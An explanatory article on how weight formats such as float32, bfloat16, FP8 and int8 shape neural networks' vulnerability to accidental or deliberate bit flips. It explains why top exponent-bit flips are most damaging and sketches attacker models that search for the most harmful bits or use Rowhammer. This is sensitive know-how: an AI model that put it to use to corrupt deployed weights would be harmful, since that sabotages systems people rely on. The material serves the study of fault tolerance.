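# How numeric precision and weight format shape a neural network's vulnerability to bit flips

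## How are a model's weights stored, and what is a bit flip?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets their values, and a large language model has billions of them. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes for a particular input. Computers hold both as bits, zeros and ones, and a number format is the rule for reading a group of bits as a number.

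A bit flip is a stored 0 that becomes 1, or a stored 1 that becomes 0, through a hardware fault or an attack. Its effect on a weight depends on the format. In 32-bit floating point, long the default, some flips change a weight by one part in ten million, while one can multiply it by 2^128. Quantization stores weights as small integers, which a scale converts back to real values. A flip in an 8-bit integer weight changes it by at most about the size of the largest weight that shares its scale. Developers adopted quantization to save memory and time, and several security researchers then credited it with some protection against flips. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, argue that this protection holds only for flips spread over all of a model's bits.

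### Weights in memory

An error in a weight lasts longer than an error in an activation. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo et al., 2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which a service loads the trained network into memory and keeps the weights constant while it answers requests. A wrong weight therefore affects the computation for every later input that uses it until someone reloads the model, while a wrong activation disappears with the input that produced it. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction for training. The network uses a faulty activation and then discards it, but a fault in a weight gradient, the signal that training uses to correct a weight, passes into the weights and stays there.

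Bits flip by accident when cosmic radiation strikes a chip, when a manufacturing defect slips past testing, or when the silicon wears out. Often nothing crashes and no warning appears, and engineers call this silent data corruption. Tyagi and colleagues cite Meta, which blamed it for six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training a language model, and Google, which estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Those counts include faults anywhere in the machines, so they only loosely indicate how often a stored weight changes. Attackers can also flip bits on purpose, most often with Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly activates the same rows of a memory chip until charge leaks from cells in nearby rows and some of their bits change.

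### Floating-point formats

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a group of exponent bits gives a power of two, and the mantissa bits give the digits that this power multiplies. Write s for the sign bit, e for the exponent bits read as a whole number, m for the mantissa bits read as a whole number, and M for the number of mantissa bits. Then:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × (1 + m / 2^M)

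An exponent field can hold only whole numbers from zero up, so each format has a fixed bias that is subtracted from the field to represent negative powers as well. In float32 the bias is 127, or 01111111 in binary. Any number smaller than 2 in magnitude has an exponent field of 127 or less, so the field's first bit, the top exponent bit, is 0. The same is true in the other formats, whose biases are 15 (01111) and 7 (0111). Nearly all trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0 unless someone has rescaled them.

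Two exponent codes work differently. When the exponent field is all zeros, the formula loses its leading 1 and the value is (−1)^s × 2^(1 − bias) × m / 2^M, which gives zero and the tiny "subnormal" numbers next to it. When the field is all ones, the value in most formats is infinity if the mantissa is zero, and otherwise NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0.

The table's float32, float16 and integer layouts come from *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026). Its two FP8 rows follow *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a joint proposal from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel.

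| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | Bias | Finite range | Infinity | NaN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 127 | about ±3.4 × 10^38 | exponent all ones, mantissa 0 | exponent all ones, mantissa not 0 |
| float16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 15 | ±65,504 | same rule | same rule |
| bfloat16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 127 | about ±3.4 × 10^38 | same rule | same rule |
| FP8 E5M2 | 1 / 5 / 2 | 15 | ±57,344 | same rule | same rule |
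| FP8 E4M3 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 7 | ±448 | none | only exponent 1111 with mantissa 111 |
| int8 | 8 bits, two's complement | none | −128 to 127, times the scale | none | none |
| int4 | 4 bits, two's complement | none | −8 to 7, times the scale | none | none |

Float16 and bfloat16 divide their 16 bits differently between exponent and mantissa. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) point out in *TFL* that bfloat16 keeps float32's full exponent range but has fewer mantissa bits, so it is in effect float32 with the last 16 bits cut off. Float16 has more mantissa bits than bfloat16 but covers a far narrower range.

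E4M3 departs from the usual floating-point rules, under which its largest value would be 240. Micikevicius and colleagues dropped infinity and kept only one NaN pattern per sign, which freed codes for seven more magnitudes, from 256 to 448. They recommend E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients. Even so, E4M3's range is narrow, and some networks need a separate scaling factor for each tensor (an array of numbers, such as all the weights of one layer). The factor typically brings the tensor's largest magnitude close to the format's maximum. This scaling shifts weights to higher exponent codes, so the rule that the top exponent bit is 0 no longer applies to them.

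"FP8" is also not quite one standard. *Unit Scaling* (2023) compares several proposals and notes that all except the one from Micikevicius and colleagues raise the usual exponent bias by one, which halves the value of an ordinary bit pattern. Implementations also differ in how they convert numbers outside a format's range. According to *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats with test values, 1000 becomes 448 in some implementations of E4M3 and NaN in others.

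### Integers with a scale

An integer format has no exponent. Each weight is a small whole number q, the code, and a real number outside the code, the scale, fixes how much one step is worth:

value = scale × (q − zero point)

To store a real number r, the software computes q = round(r / scale) + zero point. The zero point lets a range that is not symmetric around zero use all the codes. For weights, it is usually 0. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, written for its on-device model runtime, sets the zero point of int8 weights to 0 and limits their codes to −127 to 127. The code −128 therefore never occurs in an uncorrupted LiteRT weight, but flipping the first bit of the code 0 (00000000) produces it (10000000).

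That pattern stands for −128 because int8 uses two's complement, the usual way of writing signed integers. The first bit of an int8 code counts for −128, and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, as in ordinary binary. In int4, the bits count for −8, 4, 2 and 1. The first bit determines the sign, but unlike the sign bit of a floating-point number, it also has a place value.

Quantized models may use one scale for a whole tensor, for each channel, or for each block of a few dozen weights. With smaller groups, each scale fits its weights more closely, but storing the extra scales takes more memory. They also keep a few small tensors, such as biases, at high precision, in int32 or floating point.

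### One weight in each format

Most weights in a trained tensor are much smaller in magnitude than the largest one. For example, a tensor whose largest magnitude is 0.5 might contain a weight of 0.01.

In float32, 0.01 is 1.28 × 2^−7. The exponent field holds −7 + 127 = 120, which is 01111000, and the 23 mantissa bits hold the closest approximation of the fraction 0.28. In int8 with one scale for the tensor, the largest magnitude, here 0.5, gets the code 127, so the scale is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039. Dividing 0.01 by that gives 2.54, which rounds to 3. The stored byte is 00000011, which reads back as 0.0118, 18% too high even without a bit flip.

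| Format | Stored bits for 0.01 | Value read back |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0 01111000 01000111101011100001010 | 0.0099999998 |
| float16 | 0 01000 0100011111 | 0.010002 |
| bfloat16 | 0 01111000 0100100 | 0.010010 |
| E5M2, unscaled | 0 01000 01 | 0.009766 |
| E4M3, unscaled | 0 0000 101 | 0.009766 |
| E4M3, with 0.5 scaled to 448 | 0 1010 001 | 0.010045 |
| int8, scale 0.5/127 | 00000011 | 0.011811 |
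| int4, scale 0.5/7 | 0000 | 0 |

In the int4 row, the weight rounds to zero. Rounding like this is why 4-bit formats rarely use one scale for a whole tensor. If the largest weight in a smaller block around it were 0.05, the scale would be 0.05/7 and the weight would get the code 1, which reads back as about 0.007.

Int8 limits how much a single bit flip can change a weight, but the smallest change a flip can cause is much larger than in float32. In float32, flipping the last mantissa bit moves the example weight by less than a billionth. In int8, flipping the last bit turns the code 3 into 2 and moves the weight by 0.0039, about four million times as much.

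### Which formats are in use

Developers' documents from 2025 and 2026 show nearly all of these formats in use, often several in one model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the raw weights in bfloat16, at 64 GB for the 31-billion-weight model. A version in Q4_0, a format with 4-bit codes in blocks, takes 19.2 GB. Versions for phones mix int4 and int2 weights and use int8 activations. The team also added a scaling factor to each block of the network to keep activations within the range of float16, so that the models run stably in that format.

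DeepSeek (2026) keeps the optimizer's master weights in float32 during the final phase of training its V4 models, rounds most of them to a 4-bit floating-point format, and converts the result to E4M3 for the arithmetic. The finished models run with those weights in 4-bit form. The 4-bit weights belong to the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model, a design with many parallel sub-networks, only a few of which process each word or word fragment. The remaining weights are in FP8, according to the official model card cited in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026).

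MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format. Each weight has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, and every 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight (*QATFactory*, 2026). NVIDIA's variant, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 and averages 4.5 bits. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports MXFP4 for the expert weights, which make up over 90% of the parameters. The remaining layers are in bfloat16. According to NVIDIA's documentation for the smaller model, the reference implementation converts all the weights to bfloat16 when it loads them. The weights may therefore have a different format in memory than in the downloaded file, and a bit flip in memory acts on the in-memory format.

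Plain integers remain common. Int8 is the basis of LiteRT, and NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types* lists int8 and int4 for TensorRT, the company's software for running trained models on its chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* model card describes native int4 weights, produced by the same method as for the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking. The developers trained Kimi K2 Thinking with the rounding already in place, according to NVIDIA's *kimi k2 thinking* (2025) page. FP8 has also become an ordinary release format for large open models. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists FP8 versions of MiniMax-M2 from October 2025, Nemotron 3 Super from March 2026 and Granite 4.2 from August 2026. Qwen's official releases come in bfloat16, FP8 and int4, with one scale per 128 weights for int4, according to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction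 Tasks* (2026).

### Random flips, chosen flips and how to measure the damage

Random flips can land on any bit of the weights, which makes them the natural model of accidents. The chance that a random flip hits the most significant bit of a weight's exponent depends on the format: it is 1 in 32 in float32 and 1 in 16 in float16 or bfloat16. Chosen flips land on bits that someone has selected for the damage they do. Abumandour and colleagues describe the common procedure, in which an attacker who has the weights and some test data looks for the bit whose flip most increases the network's error, flips it, and repeats the search on the damaged network.

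Attackers cannot always choose which bits flip. Hong and colleagues distinguish a "surgical" attacker, who can flip a bit at an intended location, from a "blind" one, who can cause flips but cannot control where they land. A blind attack has the same effect on the network as random flips. In an intermediate case, the attacker can choose a tensor but not which bits flip inside it.

A network that tolerates random bit flips may still be vulnerable to flips chosen by an attacker. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work by Qin and colleagues, in which an image classifier lost no more than 5% accuracy with random errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. That result measures typical damage, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case.

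Studies of bit flips often judge damage by comparing a model's accuracy with chance accuracy, which is the accuracy of a model that always gives the most common answer. A model at chance accuracy is useless, even if it still runs without errors. Chance accuracy is 10% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten equal classes, 0.1% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and about 25% on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions with four options.

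Relative accuracy drop is the accuracy lost after a flip divided by the accuracy before it:

relative accuracy drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Hong and colleagues count a weight as vulnerable if at least one of its bits, when flipped, causes a relative accuracy drop of more than 10%. For a network that starts at 76% accuracy, the threshold is a loss of about 7.6 percentage points, which is noticeable but far from total failure.

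The relative drop is hard to compare across tasks because chance accuracy limits how large it normally gets. A ResNet50 image classifier that falls from 76.1% to chance on ImageNet has a relative drop of 99.9%. The same fall to chance is a relative drop of 90% for a ResNet18 that starts at 95.9% on CIFAR-10, and 60% for the language model Llama-3.2-3B, which starts at 62.2% on MMLU.

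## Why can one flipped exponent bit break a float32 network?

In the formula for a float32 value, the exponent field e appears only in the factor 2^(e − 127). Number the field's eight bits from 0 for the lowest to 7 for the top exponent bit, so that bit j adds 2^j to e when it is 1. Flipping bit j from 0 to 1 raises e by 2^j, and flipping it from 1 to 0 lowers e by the same amount. The sign and mantissa do not change, so the flip multiplies the weight by a power of two:

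0-to-1 flip of bit j: new weight = old weight × 2^(2^j)

1-to-0 flip of bit j: new weight = old weight × 2^(−2^j)

Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by a factor that squares with each step up the exponent field. The factor is 2 for bit 0, then 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion and about 1.8 × 10^19, and for the top bit it is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) derive this rule in *RangeGuard* for bfloat16, whose eight exponent bits work exactly as float32's do. A mantissa flip changes a weight by at most half its value, and a sign flip leaves the magnitude unchanged.

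The weight 0.01 from the earlier example is 1.28 × 2^−7, with 120 (01111000) in its exponent field. These are its eight possible exponent flips:

| Exponent bit | Flip | New exponent field | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (top) | 0 to 1 | 11111000 (248) | 2^128 | 3.4 × 10^36 |
| 6 | 1 to 0 | 00111000 (56) | 2^−64 | 5.4 × 10^−22 |
| 5 | 1 to 0 | 01011000 (88) | 2^−32 | 2.3 × 10^−12 |
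| 4 | 1 to 0 | 01101000 (104) | 2^−16 | 1.5 × 10^−7 |
| 3 | 1 to 0 | 01110000 (112) | 2^−8 | 0.000039 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 01111100 (124) | 16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 01111010 (122) | 4 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 01111001 (121) | 2 | 0.02 |

Hong and colleagues use the example of a weight of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2^−3. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent field from 124 to 252, so the weight becomes 1.25 × 2^125, or about 5.3 × 10^37. Flipping any of the other seven exponent bits leaves the weight between 0 and 0.625, and flipping the first mantissa bit only moves it to 0.21875.

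Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Faults on DNNs*, found that most weights in LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, have the exponent field 01111001, which stands for 2^−6. Flipping the top bit of that field multiplies the weight by 2^128, to a magnitude of roughly 2^122. The paper mistakenly gives 2^122 as the growth factor.

### Weights that become infinity or NaN

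The multiplication rule applies only when the exponent code is between 1 and 254 both before and after the flip. A top-bit flip breaks this condition for weights with a magnitude of at least 1 and less than 2. Their exponent code is 127, or 01111111, and the flip turns it into 11111111, which float32 reserves for infinity and NaN. Weights of exactly ±1 have an all-zero mantissa and become infinite, while all other weights in the range become NaN.

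A weight of 1.5 is stored as 0 01111111 followed by a mantissa of 1 and 22 zeros. Flipping the exponent's leading 0 makes the exponent all ones, and because the mantissa is not zero, the result is NaN. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives about 3.1 × 10^38 for this case, which is wrong. Multiplying 1.5 by 2^128 would not give a usable number either, since 5.1 × 10^38 is more than float32 can hold. The largest finite results come from weights just below 1. A weight of 0.99 becomes about 3.37 × 10^38, close to the top of the float32 range.

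Few ordinary weights are this large, but some small groups of parameters fall in the range. Batch normalization rescales each channel of a network's activations by multiplying it by a learned number called gamma, which is often close to 1. In *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) flipped 155,000 single bits in a U-Net that labels every pixel in images of road scenes, and found that gamma was the model's most sensitive parameter.

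### Why the top exponent bit does most of the harm

The top exponent bit is 0 for any weight below 2 in magnitude. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) reports that over 99.9% of the parameters in its U-Net models were below 2. The LeNet-5 weights all lay between about −0.6 and 0.6. So a top-bit flip in a trained network is nearly always a flip from 0 to 1, which multiplies the weight by 2^128.

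The next three bits are usually 1. Magnitudes from 2^−15 (about 0.00003) up to 2 have exponent fields from 112 to 127, or 01110000 to 01111111, so bits 6, 5 and 4 are all 1. Flipping one of them can only shrink the weight. Hong and colleagues say this is why flips in these positions rarely mattered in their networks. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) similarly found that the two bits just below the top one are nearly always 1.

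Trained weights use only a small part of the exponent range. In Nemotron-H-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, *LCT* (2026) reports that 9 to 11 of the 256 possible exponent codes cover at least 99% of the weights in each of the six largest groups. Float32 and bfloat16 reserve one exponent bit for magnitudes of 2 and above, which a typical network rarely needs, and an error in that bit produces magnitudes that never occurred in training.

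Flipping any bit except the top exponent bit cannot raise a weight from below 2 in magnitude to 2 or more, because the exponent field cannot exceed 127 while its top bit is 0. Flipping one of exponent bits 0 to 3 can still enlarge a weight within that limit, as the table for 0.01 shows.

A change of that size occasionally matters. In the 2024 U-Net study, a version of the network with 99% of its parameters pruned had a bias of about 0.107 in its last layer. Its exponent field is 01111011, and flipping the only 0 among the lower bits turns 0.107 into 1.7, enough to change the labels of pixels. In another layer, four of the 26 biases were so small that flipping bit 4 multiplied them by 65,536 and brought them to between 1 and 2, and the error rate for that bit rose visibly. A third layer had ten such biases but no more errors, which the researchers attributed to its larger activations, because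 an extra 1 or 2 matters less there.

*Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) counted harmful flips by bit position in two small networks. The top exponent bit accounted for about 93% of them in one network and 91% in the other, and most of the rest were in lower exponent bits.

For a weight of 2 or more, the pattern is reversed. The exponent field of 2.5 is 10000000. Flipping the top bit shrinks the weight almost to zero, and flipping any of the other seven enlarges it by a factor of up to 2^64. One batch normalization layer in the pruned U-Net had some gammas between 2 and 3. Top-bit flips caused fewer errors in that layer than in the others, and flips in the next four bits caused more.

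### Why only 0-to-1 flips do harm

A 1-to-0 flip in the exponent moves a weight toward zero, so the error cannot be larger than the weight itself. Losing a single weight usually has little effect on a network's output, which is why developers can prune networks. A 0-to-1 flip moves the weight away from zero, and the error can be many times larger than the original weight.

Hong and colleagues counted the bit flips that caused a relative accuracy drop of more than 10% in five of their networks. They found 11,019 such flips from 0 to 1 in the smallest network and 1,185,964 in the largest, an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. They found none from 1 to 0 in any of the five. *Functional Error Correction* reports the same asymmetry for many simultaneous errors in a ResNet-18, where accuracy dropped sharply with 0-to-1 errors and changed little with 1-to-0 errors.

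Both results apply to typical weights, which are below 2 in magnitude, and the first covers only one flip at a time. They also provide little information about attacks that flip several chosen sign bits, which *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) found more damaging than exponent flips in image models.

### How many weights are vulnerable?

A huge weight does not always ruin a network. Hong and colleagues measured how often it does by flipping one bit at a time in 19 image classifiers and counting the weights that were vulnerable by their 10% criterion.

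They could test smaller networks more thoroughly. For the eight networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every weight. For the six CIFAR-10 networks, they flipped only exponent bits and checked accuracy on a sample of the images. For the five ImageNet networks, they flipped only the top exponent bit in 20,000 randomly chosen weights and averaged the results over five draws. An exhaustive test of VGG16, which has 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days on their machines.

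| Networks | Bits flipped | Vulnerable weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seven networks with ReLU | all | 45.06–50.97% |
| MNIST, one network with PReLU | all | 99.18% |
| CIFAR-10, six networks | exponent only | 40.54–47.31% |
| ImageNet, five networks | top exponent bit only | 40.84–48.95% |

The shares are similar even though the networks range from about 22,000 to 138 million weights. Doubling a network's width barely changed the share (50.2% against 50.0%). Dropout and batch normalization, two training techniques that tend to keep weights small, lowered it by at most 6.3 percentage points. InceptionV3 had the lowest share among the ImageNet networks, but it has extra classifiers used only in training, where flips have no effect. Excluding them raised its share to 46.5%.

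When the researchers raised the threshold from a relative accuracy drop of 10% to 80%, close to half of the weights in ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3 still counted as vulnerable. The share fell as the threshold rose in the other networks they tested this way, including AlexNet and VGG16 on ImageNet, though about 40% of the weights in LeNet-5 still caused a drop of more than 50%. An 8-bit version of LeNet-5, however, had no vulnerable weights.

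A random flip is much less likely to do serious harm than a targeted one. In VGG16 on ImageNet, 42.1% of the sampled weights were vulnerable through their top exponent bit. A random flip has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting that bit, so its chance of doing serious harm is at least 42.1% / 32, or 1.32%. This is a lower bound because it treats flips in all other bits as harmless. If flips are independent, 53 are enough to make at least one harmful flip more likely than not.

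The researchers then simulated attacks in which flips landed anywhere in the memory of a program running VGG16, including its code. Across 12 memory chips with different fault rates, accuracy dropped by more than 10% in an average of 15.6 of the 25 runs per chip. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed. In one run, the network lost 99.9% of its accuracy after a single flip, but the program kept answering queries.

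Average error is a poor guide to what random flips do, because a large expected error in float32 mostly reflects a very rare event. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected size of a weight when every bit flips independently with probability p. The calculation has to leave out infinity and NaN. A top exponent bit that starts at 0 contributes a factor of (1 − p) + p × 2^128. When p is one in a trillion, this factor is about 3.4 × 10^26, even though the bit flips in only one case in a trillion. A few random flips typically cause no visible damage.

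### How one huge weight spreads through a network

About half of the weights were vulnerable in nearly all of Hong and colleagues' networks, and about half of a network's weights are positive. ReLU, the most common activation function in these networks, links these two facts because it replaces negative numbers with zero and passes positive ones on unchanged.

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a bias, and applies the activation function to the sum. Suppose a bit flip changes a weight from 0.01 to 3.4 × 10^36 and its input is 0.5. The product is 1.7 × 10^36. The other products might add up to a few units, which are lost in rounding because float32 keeps only about seven significant digits. The sum now depends on a single input. If that input is 0, as many ReLU outputs are, the product is 0 and the neuron's output is correct for that image. A weight of infinity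 or NaN corrupts the sum even when the input is 0, because the product is then NaN.

The effect of the flip depends on the sign of the corrupted weight. The inputs come from an earlier ReLU and are never negative, so a huge negative weight gives a huge negative sum, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron should perhaps have produced 1.3 or 0.4 instead, but the rest of the network can usually make up for the difference. A huge positive sum passes through ReLU unchanged. Bacellar and colleagues state that if the correct sum y is positive and the flip adds an error ξ to it, the error after ReLU is ξ when ξ is greater than −y, and −y otherwise. ReLU therefore limits negative errors to the size of the neuron's normal output but lets positive errors through in full.

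PReLU multiplies negative sums by a small learned slope instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of 0.25, a sum of −1.7 × 10^36 becomes −4.3 × 10^35, which is just as damaging. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, 50.24% of the weights in a small MNIST architecture were vulnerable with ReLU, and 99.18% were vulnerable with PReLU. ReLU6, which sets negative sums to zero and caps positive ones at 6, reduced the share to 1.4%.

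Even with ReLU, negative weights were vulnerable in the last layer, because no ReLU follows it, and in the first layer. Hong and colleagues hypothesized that changing a first-layer weight is much like corrupting the input image.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also used the U-Net's biases to check the role of the sign. Across the layers, the error rate from top-bit flips in biases rose and fell with the share of positive biases, which was 6 of 64 in one early layer and 30 of 32 in one late layer. The match was imperfect, since a huge positive value can still be multiplied by a zero or negative weight later in the network.

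A huge positive activation dominates the sum in every neuron that receives it. Neurons with a positive weight for it produce huge outputs, and those with a negative weight produce 0. The activations that follow are close to one enormous number multiplied by fixed weights, so their relative sizes hardly depend on the image. The final scores come out in nearly the same order for every image that activates the damaged neuron, so the network keeps giving the same answer and accuracy falls to chance. When Malekzadeh and colleagues flipped each of the 32 bits of one LeNet-5 weight in turn, flipping the top exponent bit reduced accuracy from 99% to about 10%. In a convolutional layer, the network applies the same weight at every position of the image, so the damage covers an entire channel.

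A corrupted value can overflow to infinity as it passes through the network. A value of 10^37 passes the float32 limit when multiplied by more than about 34, and subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN. Batch normalization makes overflow more likely because it divides each channel by its typical spread, which was usually much smaller than 1 in the U-Net. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues therefore conclude that a huge positive value will most likely overflow at this step. Corrupting the stored averages that batch normalization uses did negligible damage in Hong and colleagues' networks. This would make sense for the stored variance, since dividing by a huge number only shrinks the channel to nearly zero.

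Huge finite values and NaN both contribute to the damage. In the 2025 U-Net experiments, flipping the top exponent bit of a parameter in the ReLU network changed the labels of 35.45% of pixels on average. Averaged over the network's parameter sets, only 8.12% of parameters lay between 1 and 2, where a flip produces NaN, so most of the errors must have come from finite values. But NaN can spoil the output even from the deepest layers of the U-Net, which contribute almost nothing to it. A huge finite value there usually has little effect, but a gamma close to 1 that became NaN still spoiled the result.

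Breier and colleagues saw the same kind of failure on physical hardware when they aimed an electromagnetic pulse at a memory chip holding the weights of four image classifiers. The float32 and float16 versions lost almost all their accuracy after one pulse. They attribute this to corrupted exponents that turned values into NaN. One pulse can corrupt many bytes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a single flipped bit.

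The effect of a flip in one of the last layer's biases can be calculated in advance. The U-Net sorts pixels into six classes, and its last layer adds one bias to the score of each class. The six biases are −0.85, 0.32, −0.03, 0.04, −0.17 and 0.11, and all have a top exponent bit of 0. If that bit flips in a negative bias, the network never predicts that class again, and every pixel that belonged to it gets a wrong label. If it flips in a positive bias, the network assigns every pixel to that class. For example, a flip in the bias of 0.11 mislabels 83.73% of the pixels, because the undamaged network assigns the other 16.27% to that class. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues averaged the six cases and predicted an error rate of 37.29% for a top-bit flip in a random bias. Their fault injections gave 34%, and they attribute the gap to the uneven number of flips that landed on each bias.

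## Are float16, bfloat16 and FP8 weights safer than float32?

Float16, bfloat16 and FP8 share float32's weak point, a top exponent bit that is 0 in nearly every unscaled weight, but the effect of flipping that bit depends on the format. With k exponent bits, flipping the top one from 0 to 1 adds 2^(k−1) to the exponent, which multiplies an ordinary weight by 2^(2^(k−1)). That factor is 2^128 for bfloat16 and float32, which have eight exponent bits; 65,536 for float16 and the FP8 format E5M2, which have five; and 256 for the FP8 format E4M3, which has four.

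The table applies this to the earlier example, a weight of 0.01 in a tensor whose largest weight is 0.5.

| Format | 0.01 after a top-bit flip | Compared with the largest weight | Top exponent bit's share of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 3.4 × 10^36 | 6.8 × 10^36 times | 1 in 32 |
| bfloat16 | 3.4 × 10^36 | 6.8 × 10^36 times | 1 in 16 |
| float16 | 655 | 1,311 times | 1 in 16 |
| E5M2, unscaled | 640 | 1,280 times | 1 in 8 |
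| E4M3, unscaled | 3.25 | 6.5 times | 1 in 8 |
| E4M3, with 0.5 scaled to 448 | 0.00004 | far smaller | 1 in 8 |

Bfloat16 is no safer than float32. In float16 the corrupted weight is far smaller, but it can still dominate a neuron's output. If the neuron's input is 0.5, the corrupted product is 328, while the other products might add up to a few units. In unscaled E4M3 the same input gives a product of 1.6. That error is about the same size as the neuron's normal output, and the later layers have a fair chance of absorbing it.

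E4M3 does so well here partly because 0.01 is small enough to be stored as a subnormal number, 0 0000 101, so the multiplication rule does not apply. The flip produces 0 1000 101, which is 1.625 × 2 = 3.25. It likewise moves all weights below 2^−6 (about 0.016) to between 2 and 3.75, and even a stored zero becomes 2. The flip multiplies larger weights by the full 256, so 0.5 becomes 128.

If the highest exponent bit flips in a weight with a magnitude from 1 up to 2, the weight becomes infinity or NaN in float16, bfloat16 and E5M2, as it does in float32. In E4M3, the same flip turns 1 into 256 and 1.75 into 448, and only 1.875 becomes NaN.

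Float16 arithmetic also overflows to infinity sooner than float32, because float16's largest finite number is 65,504. Multiplying a weight of 655 by an activation of about 100 is enough to exceed it. NVIDIA's matrix units multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in float32 (*MPGemmFI*, Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023), so on these units the overflow happens only if the software then rounds the sum back to float16.

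### Below the top bit, the formats hardly differ

Hassan and Rehman (2026), in *UniCASE*, converted the weights of three image classifiers to float64, float32, float16 and bfloat16 and compared the bits. A given weight nearly always had the same sign bit, the same four lowest exponent bits and the same five highest mantissa bits in all four formats.

The exponent biases of float32 (127) and float16 (15) differ by a multiple of 16, so the last four bits of the exponent field are the same in both formats for a given weight. For 0.01, the field is 01111000 in float32 and 01000 in float16, and both end in 1000. Flipping one of those four bits therefore has the same effect in either format. Float16 has only one exponent bit above them, while float32 and bfloat16 have four, of which usually only the top one is 0.

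Hassan and Rehman used this regularity to design a 16-bit format. One bit replaces the upper exponent bits. It is 0 for magnitudes from 2^−15 up to 2, and 1 for magnitudes from 2 up to 2^17. Flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, as in float16. Faults in this bit, in the sign bit or in the two highest of the remaining exponent bits lowered accuracy by up to 80%, and the format reserves five of its 16 bits for error correction. A sign flip leaves a weight's magnitude unchanged, so a loss that large probably comes from many faults at once. The test therefore gives little evidence about single flips, but it suggests that flips in the top position can still do harm when they multiply a weight by 2^16 instead of 2^128.

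### One critical bit per weight

Each weight has one top exponent bit, whether it is stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits. A single flip at a random position is therefore twice as likely to hit a top exponent bit in float16 or bfloat16 as in float32, and four times as likely in FP8.

Hong and colleagues estimated that a random bit flip in a float32 VGG16 has a 1.32% chance of doing serious harm. Bfloat16 has the same exponent field as float32, so the share of vulnerable weights should be about the same, but each weight has half as many bits. The chance of serious harm per flip would then be at least 2.63%, and 26 flips instead of 53 would make at least one harmful flip more likely than not.

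But if every stored bit has the same small probability of flipping by accident, a 16-bit model has on average half as many flips as its float32 version and the same number of top-bit flips. Measured by top-bit flips, bfloat16 and float32 are therefore equally exposed.

Whether experimenters inject a fixed number of flips or flip bits at a constant rate can decide which format looks safer. Hassan and Rehman injected the same number of flips into their 16-bit format as into float32 models with twice as many bits, which doubled the shorter format's fault rate per bit. Most of the studies below inject a fixed number of flips per trial, usually one, which puts shorter formats at a disadvantage they would not have under a constant rate per bit.

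### How scaling changes FP8

Scaling changes the picture for E4M3 more than its short exponent does. With 0.5 scaled to 448, the weight of 0.01 has a stored value of 9 (0 1010 001), and its top exponent bit is already 1. These are all eight possible flips:

| Bit | Flip | New stored value | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −9 | −0.010 |
| Exponent bit 3 (top) | 1 to 0 | 0.035 | 0.00004 |
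| Exponent bit 2 | 0 to 1 | 144 | 0.161 |
| Exponent bit 1 | 1 to 0 | 2.25 | 0.0025 |
| Exponent bit 0 | 0 to 1 | 18 | 0.020 |
| Mantissa bit 2 | 0 to 1 | 13 | 0.015 |
| Mantissa bit 1 | 0 to 1 | 11 | 0.012 |
| Mantissa bit 0 | 1 to 0 | 8 | 0.009 |

The worst flip gives 0.161, about a third of the largest weight. No finite result can exceed the largest weight in the tensor, because that weight already occupies the highest finite code. Within this limit, a flip can still turn a negligible weight into one of the largest in its tensor. For example, a top-bit flip changes a stored value of 1, which stands for about 0.0011, to 256, which stands for 0.29. Scaled E4M3 behaves much like int8 in both respects.

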